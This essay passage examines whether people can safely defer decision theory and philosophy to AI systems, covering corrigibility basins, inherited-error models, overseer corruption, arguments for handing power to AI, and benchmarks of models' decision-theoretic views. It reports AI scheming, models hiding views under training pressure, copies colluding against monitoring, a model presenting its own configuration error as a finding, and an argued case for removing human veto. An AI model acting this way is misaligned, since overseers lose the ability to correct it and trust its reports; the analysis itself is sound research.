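Christiano uses the term "basin of attraction" for the range of starting points from which this works, because systems that begin anywhere in it end up in roughly the same place. He compares them to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, where a small slip in the ravine does no harm. Designers then don't have to give the first system exactly the right values or philosophical views.

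Christiano admits that this is a simplification, and that some small changes to a mind would still make it lose its corrigibility. An agent that accepts correction only because it serves long-term goals shared with its overseer is also unsafe, because the two become adversaries as soon as their goals differ slightly. A system that learns corrigibility in training may also lose it in unfamiliar situations. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on them.

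The hotel example works because the overseer notices the noise. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that developers will quickly fix the errors they can detect and then run out of "fuel" before they reach the important ones. He imagines someone building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. Leaks show up at once and are easy to fix. But the ship must survive a storm in mid-ocean after ten years of wear, so the builder has to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and allow for it. For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm might come after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

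Gillen thinks AI developers are worse placed than the shipbuilder, because they understand so little about how training affects behaviour in situations far from those seen in training. They can train a system not to repeat a bad behaviour without knowing whether they have removed its cause. Asking the system for help doesn't solve this, since it too would be guessing about situations it has not met. He lists thinking about "infinities and weird hypothetical situations" among the things that might change a mind's goals, and much of the literature on acausal trade involves thinking of this kind.

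A commenter asked why the system couldn't notice such a change as it began and report it. Gillen agreed that some changes might be gradual enough for that, but expected many to happen as soon as the system turned its attention to them. He concludes that corrigibility almost certainly won't survive this kind of development. His confidence comes from his own attempts to imagine designs that would pass every test and fail later, so it is weaker evidence than the shipbuilding argument. There is very little experimental evidence either way. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed up the proposal.

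### The basin of good deference

Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, extends the idea from corrigibility to wisdom and competence. It is mainly about managing the risks of AI, including aligning successors, staying ahead of less careful developers and buying time. Greenblatt discusses philosophy as one of several kinds of work that people can't easily check, and makes only a few remarks about acausal trade and decision theory. Greenblatt also assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against them.

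A system is in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it would make its successors more aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation, without causing a catastrophe along the way. Each generation has to be wiser as well as more corrigible, and wisdom probably has to improve by more than ordinary capabilities work would achieve. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to get into.

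Staying in the basin takes effort, which Greenblatt treats as a tax on progress. If a developer needs 100 units of research effort to reach a new level of capability, and another 50 to keep systems at that level in the basin, the tax is 50%. It could be negligible or 1,000%. If the extra work takes three months during a race and the nearest rival is one month behind, the AI systems have to gain another two months, perhaps by negotiating a delay, or else accept more risk. Greenblatt expects the tax to become small eventually, partly because AI labour will become abundant and he thinks it helps more with this work than with capabilities research, which depends more on computing power.

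He wants the first systems to match top human experts in safety research and in judgement about how to make the situation go well. He wouldn't wait for systems much smarter than that, because they would be harder to align and more likely to scheme. The first systems would have to keep up this standard through the equivalent of decades of human work.

Greenblatt doesn't think the wide disagreement among top experts is a serious objection. He names Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, who disagree hugely, and says that judgement comparable to any of theirs would probably be good enough. Poor choices within that range might make the work five times slower, but evidence could resolve many of the disagreements, and AI systems would have enough labour to try several strategies at once.

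This is a good answer for alignment research, where an experiment can show that a method has failed, but a much weaker one for decision theory. If a developer ran one group of AI systems on CDT and another on EDT, supporters of the two theories would see the results and still disagree about which group had chosen rationally.

If the first systems are good enough, Greenblatt puts their chance of managing the risks successfully at ">90%?", even with a lead of only about a month. A system running at fifty times human speed would do about four years' thinking in that time. If developers had only a 50% chance of building systems that good, the probability of success by this route would be about 45%. Greenblatt's estimate also concerns avoiding catastrophe, so it doesn't mean that the systems would probably find the right answer to Newcomb's problem.

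In a footnote, Greenblatt lists mishandling acausal trade and making "hasty and incorrect commitments" among the catastrophes that AI systems could cause without taking over. He wants the first systems to think about decision theory "in a reasonable way", but isn't sure what that looks like. He advises developers to check directly that a system's views on acausal trade and decision theory seem reasonable or at least well argued. So his version of deferral includes some of the checking that DiGiovanni wants before a handoff.

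Greenblatt also suggests that developers test whether a system can reproduce or improve on unpublished research from MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk. A system that had never seen the research could not simply repeat it. Success would show that the system could do this kind of work about as well as the researchers, which is roughly his target, but not that the researchers were right. He worries that training on human feedback may be a very bad way to produce good philosophers. A system might spend the equivalent of thirty years on a problem and make much less progress than people would in that time.

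### A simple model of inherited error

A simple model with invented numbers shows when inherited errors shrink and when they grow. Consider the share of important judgements on some subject that a system gets wrong, measured against what people would endorse on reflection. Each generation keeps a share *r* of the old error and adds an amount *b*:

new error = *r* × old error + *b*

If *r* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.01, each generation removes a fifth of the old error and adds one percentage point. The error settles at 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.05, or 5%, where the amount removed equals the amount added. If no check detects the error, no generation removes any of it, so *r* is 1 and the error grows by one percentage point with each generation.

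| Share of old error kept (*r*) | Start | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 9.9% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 20% | 22.9% | 25.5% | 30.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | Keeps growing |

Weak checks are not enough to stop judgement from getting worse. When *r* is 0.98, each generation removes some of the old error but adds more, so the share of wrong judgements rises until it reaches half.

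The value of *r* will differ between subjects. It should be low for programming, because a program with a mistake often crashes. There is no similarly obvious sign when a system misjudges how a distant superintelligence reasons. Suppose developers track 100 subjects, each with an error of 20% at the start, and *r* is 0.8 for 99 of them and 1 for the last. After twenty generations, the average error has fallen to about 5.5%, but the error in the last subject has doubled to 40%. Developers who looked only at the average would think the systems' judgement was steadily improving.

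A system with bad judgement is probably also worse at finding its own mistakes, so *r* should rise with the error. Suppose *r* is 0.7 plus the current error. If the first system has a 20% error, its successor has a 19% error, and later generations end up near 4%. If the first system has a 30% error, its successor has a 31% error, and later generations keep getting worse. The edge of the basin, above which errors grow, is at about 26%. Greenblatt's hope depends on the first system's error being below such an edge. Nobody knows where the edge is for real systems, or whether it is in the same place for philosophy as for engineering.

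Looking for contradictions can remove some of a system's errors even without outside feedback, but it can't remove a mistaken assumption that all the system's views share. This is DiGiovanni's "garbage in, garbage out" worry.

A commenter on Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) was more hopeful, suggesting that a system could look for mistakes using its best current idea of what a mistake is. People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about particular values, and they can see which principles are useful in practice. The commenter guessed that the basin was very thick in some directions and very thin in others. Decision theory looks like one of the thin directions, because CDT and EDT recommend the same thing in nearly all ordinary cases, so people seldom see in practice which is more useful.

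### Letting each generation grade the next

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, proposes a way to supply the missing check. Human philosophers would grade AI systems' skill at philosophy, and developers would use the grades to train systems slightly better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder". The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. For example, many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write like him.

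The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. This is fair, but it limits what successive generations of AI can correct. In Newcomb's problem, brilliant defences of taking one box and of taking both should get equally high marks, so the next generation would include better advocates of each choice. If the graders gave extra marks for agreeing with them, they would pass on their own view even if it was wrong.

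Adelstein sees a similar danger in ethics, where the ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. He replies that anyone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and that competent enough philosophers might recognise the true moral theory. But biologists had fossils and breeding experiments to help them agree. He also suggests training several lines of AI philosophers and trusting them where they converge. Their agreement is more reassuring if the lines have different graders and training data, because otherwise they could all inherit the same mistake.

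Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this kind of recursive self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. They also discussed whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to evaluate work beyond one's own level. Moorhouse's doubt seems reasonable, because small grading errors add up. If graders have a 90% chance of preferring the better philosopher to a merely more persuasive one, they have about a 35% chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row. Later graders might catch some of the wrong choices, but only if they could see what earlier graders had missed.

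### When overseers make mistakes

People could check the whole process, but they also make errors. Dai points out that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent that may have a distorted version of the overseer's true preferences. This assumes that people can be wrong about their own values. If an overseer gave too much weight to a current ideology, refused to listen to arguments against it, or chose advisers who always agreed, an AI that faithfully helped them would also help them remain mistaken.

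Christiano's argument therefore seems to need a basin of attraction around human values as well as one around corrigibility. Dai adds that if human values do have such a basin, corrigibility loses some of its special appeal, because an AI system that tried to learn human values directly could start with a few mistakes and rely on the same basin to correct them.

One commenter replied that corrigible systems at least reduce the risk of locking in the wrong preferences, whereas a system that learned values directly might lock in its best guess. Dai thought the risk was still very high if overseers had bad attitudes to changing their minds. Another commenter described a slower danger, in which each step that people and AI systems take together might seem reasonable at the time, yet the steps could lead to several futures, including some that people today would find appalling. People in those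 futures would have grown up in a society that AI systems had helped build, so their approval would be weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

Dai's worry that an AI system's questions could corrupt the people who answer them applies to acausal trade too. Suppose a system asks its overseer whether to accept offers from distant minds. To ask properly, it has to explain simulations, copies and acausal trade. An overseer who spends an hour on a clear argument that they are probably a simulated copy may answer differently from one who heard the objections first. The system could influence the answer this way without intending to. If it has learned which explanations get quick, confident answers, it may keep using them even when those answers are poor.

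Rohin Shah suggested that an AI system could help its overseers develop a theory of how values become corrupted, and hold back the dangerous questions until they had one. Dai thought this would require a way to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which is a hard philosophical problem. He also doubted that people would undo any corruption that happened in the meantime. Shah's suggestion works well for acausal trade, since people can leave offers unanswered for a long time, but less well for strategic decisions during a race, when waiting may also be dangerous.

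The same thing could happen to people who aren't overseers. *AI for AI for epistemics* warns that, where nobody has a reliable way to check the answers, powerful AI tools might lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing. If people came to trust such tools and the tools kept recommending themselves, the misplaced trust could last. In the model above, this would push *r* towards 1, because people would miss mistakes they might once have caught.

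Overseers can also damage an AI system's reasoning. Dai (2025), in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, argues that philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about them. But a system that thinks there may be objective moral truths can't be sure that it ought to do what people want. Training that penalises this doubt might teach the system to hide what it thinks or to reason badly, for example by firmly believing that there are no such truths. A corrigible system would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong.

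Dai had only recently thought of this argument and was unsure how much weight to give it. A commenter suggested dividing the work between systems that research philosophy but have no sense of themselves as agents, systems that plan on people's behalf, and tools that only follow instructions. This could also help with decision theory, because a research system could defend EDT in an essay without acting on it, though people would still have to decide which essays to believe.

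Greenblatt expects developers to put pressure on AI systems' judgement. A system that reasons well might conclude that its developer has been reckless, or express unwelcome opinions about religion or politics. The developer would then have a reason to train those opinions out of it, or to avoid building systems that reason well.

### Who should have the final say

Greenblatt wants people to keep the long-run decisions about values, so in his plan corrigible AI systems would deal with the immediate dangers, acquire influence and resources, and hand both back to people. He contrasts this with an "aligned sovereign", a system that pursues good outcomes directly instead of answering to anyone. He considers building a sovereign substantially worse by default, because it adds difficulties and risks.

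Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), defends something much closer to a sovereign. He argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and should change their values when they find good moral arguments. He expects them to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster. He also thinks people would ignore good moral advice. He says that if a superintelligent system told people that wild animal suffering was enormously important, most of them probably wouldn't care much.

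He guesses that a world run on a reasonable compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If so, leaving people in charge would probably lose more than 99% of the future's potential value. These guesses explain why he thinks keeping people in control is so dangerous.

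Adelstein would not hand over power to AI systems until there was strong evidence that they were not scheming. They would also need to have coherent preferences, be willing to change their values for good reasons, and have succeeded at lower-stakes work such as running a company. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best human philosophers. If the systems found that there were no moral facts, they would look for a compromise between the views that people would reach on reflection.

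Adelstein argues that once AI systems are better at moral decisions than people, a human veto would do more harm than good, like letting a complete beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Carlsen's wins show that he is the better player. The comparison assumes that people could tell just as reliably when an AI system had become a better moral philosopher than they are, which is much less certain. If people are wrong about a system's ability, the veto may be the only check on errors that the system can't detect in itself.

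The two plans could follow one another. Greenblatt is mostly concerned with the first systems that people defer to, while Adelstein discusses whether to hand over the large decisions and says little about when. People could keep control at first and give it to reflective AI systems once they had better ways to judge them. If Christiano is right that settling space a thousand years later would lose only about a millionth of its value, they would lose little by waiting. Adelstein worries that people would use the time to lock in bad values or institutions of their own. Limiting irreversible decisions by people as well as AI systems would reduce that danger.

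Adelstein also proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. This could satisfy people who care mostly about life on Earth. But it would give the AI systems most of what anyone could offer in acausal trade, so a mistaken decision theory could do more damage than if people also controlled distant resources.

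If people hand control to AI systems early, Adelstein would like a legal process for taking it back. In the Forethought interview, he and Moorhouse discussed whether to keep that option or to "tie ourselves to the mast". The process would help only if the AI systems respected it and people could still recognise when to use it. After relying on several generations of AI for advice, people might have to ask the same systems whether anything had gone wrong.

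## What current AI systems show about philosophical work and the timing of a handoff

Researchers have begun to gather evidence on how good AI systems will be at philosophy by the time people rely on them, which is partly an empirical question. Since 2024, they have had a test designed specifically for decision theory.

### Tests on Newcomb-like problems

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, by Oesterheld and several colleagues, covers problems in which an agent's choice is informative about what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. It has two kinds of multiple-choice question. Ability questions, such as which act CDT recommends in a given case, have an answer that decision theorists of every school should accept. Attitude questions ask what to do when the schools disagree, so they have no answer key.

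*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both attitude and ability questions. One attitude question asks whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. An ability question asks whether Alice, who is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask.

If Alice follows EDT, she has good reason to wear the mask. When she can see into box B, her choice gives her no evidence about its contents, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,000. With the mask on, she faces the original problem, so she takes one box and almost certainly gets $1,000,000. To answer questions like this reliably, a model has to work out what a theory implies in an unfamiliar case, whether or not its own answers favor that theory.

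In 2024, the models that did better on the ability questions also leaned more towards EDT on the attitude questions. The dataset has since grown to 407 ability questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Random guessing would score 40% on the ability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

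Leading models therefore know what the standard theories recommend, at least in cases short enough for a multiple-choice question. This is good news for the kind of assistant Thornley wants, which would explain philosophical positions without acting on any of them. It is much weaker evidence about unsolved problems, such as how to define logical counterfactuals, because nobody knows the answers needed to grade a test on them.

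### What the models favour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms the link between ability and agreement with EDT in more recent models. It also reports that both rose when a model had more computing power to think about each question. A developer who measures a model's attitudes when it has little computing power may therefore misjudge what it will favour with more.

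"Agreement with EDT" may be the wrong description, because the dataset does not score functional decision theory separately. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. The model chose the answer it thought the theory recommended in 100 of them. In 90 transcripts it concluded that the theory agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that the theory agreed with CDT instead, and it chose that answer 10 times.

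One of these cases was the scandal blackmail that Soares and Fallenstein described, in which an EDT agent pays $100 million for nothing. Mythos 5 refused to pay and explained the reason well. But it also recognised the puzzle, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and noted that refusal was the expected answer. Anthropic accepts that the model's awareness of being tested may explain some of its choice. The model might have given the same answer and explanation just because it knew what was expected, so this is poor evidence about what it would do if a real blackmailer wrote to it.

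An informal check from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, shows how little one can infer from a right answer to a famous puzzle. All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty. The author then asked whether they would still take one box if the million dollars became $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010. EDT and functional decision theory therefore recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does in either case.

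DeepSeek's and Kimi's models switched to taking both boxes. Grok did the same calculation, got similar figures and still took one box. EDT supports that choice only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time, and CDT never supports it. Grok seems to have learned that one-boxing is the answer to Newcomb's problem without learning when the reason for it applies. The author didn't run the prompts many times and thought their wording might have affected the results, so the check can't show how common this is.

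It is also unclear why the models agree on the original problem, since professional philosophers are divided on it. In a 2020 survey that the post cites, the largest group, about 39%, took both boxes. The models may have learned one-boxing from online forums or from human raters who like cooperative-sounding answers, or they may have found the correct answer. They probably share too much training text for their agreement to be strong evidence that one-boxing is correct.

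Some attitude questions also measure more than one thing. Cooper gives the example of a question about whether an AI assistant must warn the programmer when it notices that a training program will make another agent behave more as CDT recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no in all four attempts, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model could easily answer no because it thinks an assistant has no duty to mention such things.

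### How training can change a model's attitude

Developers can also change these attitudes without meaning to. Suppose they train a model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The developers sample a batch of answers, score each against the rest of the batch, and reinforce the ones that score above average.

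If 80% of the batch cooperates, a cooperative answer earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points on average, and a defecting answer earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Defecting earns exactly one point more whatever share cooperates, so training keeps reinforcing it. Eventually every copy defects and gets 0, although each would have got 1 if all had cooperated.

Researchers who tried this on the open model Kimi K2.6 found that it also changed the model's stated opinions. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when they asked it which decision theory was correct. They designed the training to make the effect as easy as possible to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in a commercial model. The result is still a clear example of what worries DiGiovanni. Training changed the model's attitude to an open philosophical question, although it included no claim that CDT was correct.

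Pushing models towards EDT also carries a risk. Anthropic points out that models that favour EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses the share of decision-theory questions that two agents answer identically as one measure of how alike they are, and finds that telling models about such similarities can lead them to cooperate. The effect varies drastically between models, so a developer would have to test its own models.

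### Judging arguments

Most of the deferred work would involve weighing arguments for and against the theories, which is harder than knowing what they recommend. Cooper and colleagues built a separate test of this skill, using 560 short texts that each take a position, on subjects including decision theory and risks from AI, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated the arguments using detailed criteria. According to Epoch AI, a model's score depends on how closely its ratings correlate with the experts' ratings. The test doesn't require anyone to know which positions are true, since a convinced two-boxer can still recognise a good argument for taking one box.

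Another of their tests checks for contradictions. If one instance of a model estimates a 30% chance that distant civilisations exist, and another estimates a 40% chance that they exist and would trade with us, the two estimates can't both be right.

Cooper and colleagues combine the tests into an index weighted 60% on judging arguments, 20% on consistency and 20% on the ability questions. Because human ratings are noisy, they expect that even an ideal judge of arguments would score only about 85 out of 100 on the first part. The index's ceiling is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and they loosely estimated that models would start to approach the ceiling on judging arguments in about a year.

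This is probably the most encouraging evidence for deferral, because it concerns contested questions and the models are clearly improving. But Cooper personally rated nearly all of the arguments. For about 50 of them, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. People agreed with one another much more than models agreed with people, so the ratings don't just reflect one person's taste. The experts could still all make the same mistake, though. If they all undervalued some argument against updateless choice, a model would score higher by undervaluing it too.

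### Work with a checker and work without one

In mathematics, a program can check the result. In November 2026, an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, settling a long-open question about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had certified the proof, and that human experts had read and understood it.

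AI systems could do the same for parts of decision theory. They might find many more results like Macé and colleagues' proof that open-minded agents face a trade-off. Lean could confirm such a proof, but it couldn't help anyone decide how to make the trade-off.

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill said ChatGPT Pro had given his work in formal philosophy an enormous boost. He was developing a theory in population ethics on which variety has value in itself, so that extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less. ChatGPT helped him formalise parts of the theory that would have been beyond his mathematical training. With similar help, a philosopher with a new idea about logical counterfactuals could probably now find out much sooner whether the mathematics works. But MacAskill's experience doesn't show that ChatGPT could answer the non-mathematical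 question of whether variety matters in itself.

Greenblatt's experience with less formal work has been much worse. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he says that AI systems seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual and writing tasks, and that they often feel as if they are bullshitting. This is one researcher's impression of models that their developers have since replaced. The models may have lacked the ability to do this work, or they may have had it and not used it, in which case better training might bring it out. Researchers could test this on proofs by changing the training and counting the successes, but on philosophical essays they would first have to agree on what counts as success.

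*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how to divide resources between lines of research. Systematic errors are harder to correct than independent ones. Suppose 101 people read an essay on decision theory, and each independently has a 60% chance of seeing that its conclusion is wrong. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all share the assumption that makes the essay look convincing, adding more readers won't correct the error.

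Epoch AI has measured work that falls between these extremes. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

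A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

None of this was philosophy, so the scores don't directly measure how well the models would do decision theory. But the same habits would be harder to catch in decision theory. Anyone at Epoch could look up the limit in the settings and see what had gone wrong. If a model based an argument about acausal trade on a careless assumption and then announced a discovery, people would have to be better philosophers than the model, or at least more careful ones, to find the mistake. A model that prefers its own work would also be a bad grader of the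 next generation.

### How far the handoff has already gone

These weaknesses would matter less if AI systems were decades away from taking over research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

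A percentage like this doesn't show which decisions people have handed to AI. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without deciding anything important about its successor. But one apparently minor choice by Claude, such as which games a new model plays in training, could also affect the successor's view of decision theory more than everything else combined.

This makes "before the handoff" an ambiguous deadline. A developer might let AI systems take over writing code in one year, designing training tasks in the next, and choosing the company's strategy two years after that. The systems' attitudes could start to shape their successors when they begin designing training tasks, but most people would date the handoff to the last step, two years later, when humans can no longer overrule the systems. People who planned to examine those attitudes just before the last step would be examining the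 results of choices that AI systems had already made.

A gradual handoff also has the advantage that, during those two years, people could still retrain a model whose attitudes had changed for the worse, as long as somebody was measuring those attitudes. Greenblatt's standard for deference, that the first systems should match top human experts in judgement, would have to apply to each kind of work separately. A model might meet it for writing code long before meeting it for designing a successor's training.

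### Whether there is enough time

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to take over AI research. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, every contributor thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Earlier that year, in the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt said he expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031 and to beat people at every job by around 2033.

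If Cooper and colleagues are right about the trend, models will become roughly as good as their expert raters at judging arguments in the second half of 2027. On the faster forecast, AI would be replacing the best researchers at about the same time, so people would have almost no chance to use good philosophical assistants before the handoff. They would have about three years on Greenblatt's forecast.

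Greenblatt also explains why AI research might come first. A researcher who wants to train a model in half the time can measure progress toward that goal. Developers can set AI systems thousands of small tasks like this and reward them for improvements. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that AI had settled hard mathematical conjectures but had not come up with anything like group theory, which gave mathematicians a new way of thinking. Greenblatt replied that models could already produce the beginnings of new theory, and that he saw a continuum between that and founding a field. He also thought AI research depends much less on deep ideas than mathematics does. Decision theory is probably more like mathematics, since it lacks a good account of what would happen if an agent chose differently. If so, AI could automate its own development well before it could supply that account.

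Some people conclude that ordinary research won't settle such questions in time. Philosophers have made little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years, so another ten are unlikely to be enough. Decision theory is also only one of several problems, including the welfare of AI systems and conflict between them, where a mistake could be disastrous. If there were five such problems, and research had an independent 50% chance of solving each in time, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%. On this view the best response is probably to pause AI development, though a pause may be hard to achieve, and people might not use it for philosophy.

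If people can make progress on these problems, AI systems as capable as people may well be able to as well, and much faster. But it still matters whether that progress comes before AI becomes much more advanced. Greenblatt's rough guess is that once AI automates its own research, it could make four or five years' progress in one. If it makes five and also speeds up philosophy threefold, then after a year philosophers will have done three years' work, but the systems they are preparing for will be five years more advanced. Philosophy would fall behind, as Dai expects, even though it had sped up.

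Short timelines are a strong argument against any plan that needs a finished decision theory before the handoff, but a much weaker one against work that people already know how to do. In one experiment, 70 training steps were enough to change Kimi's opinion of CDT, and a developer could use the same questions to check whether its own training has a similar effect.
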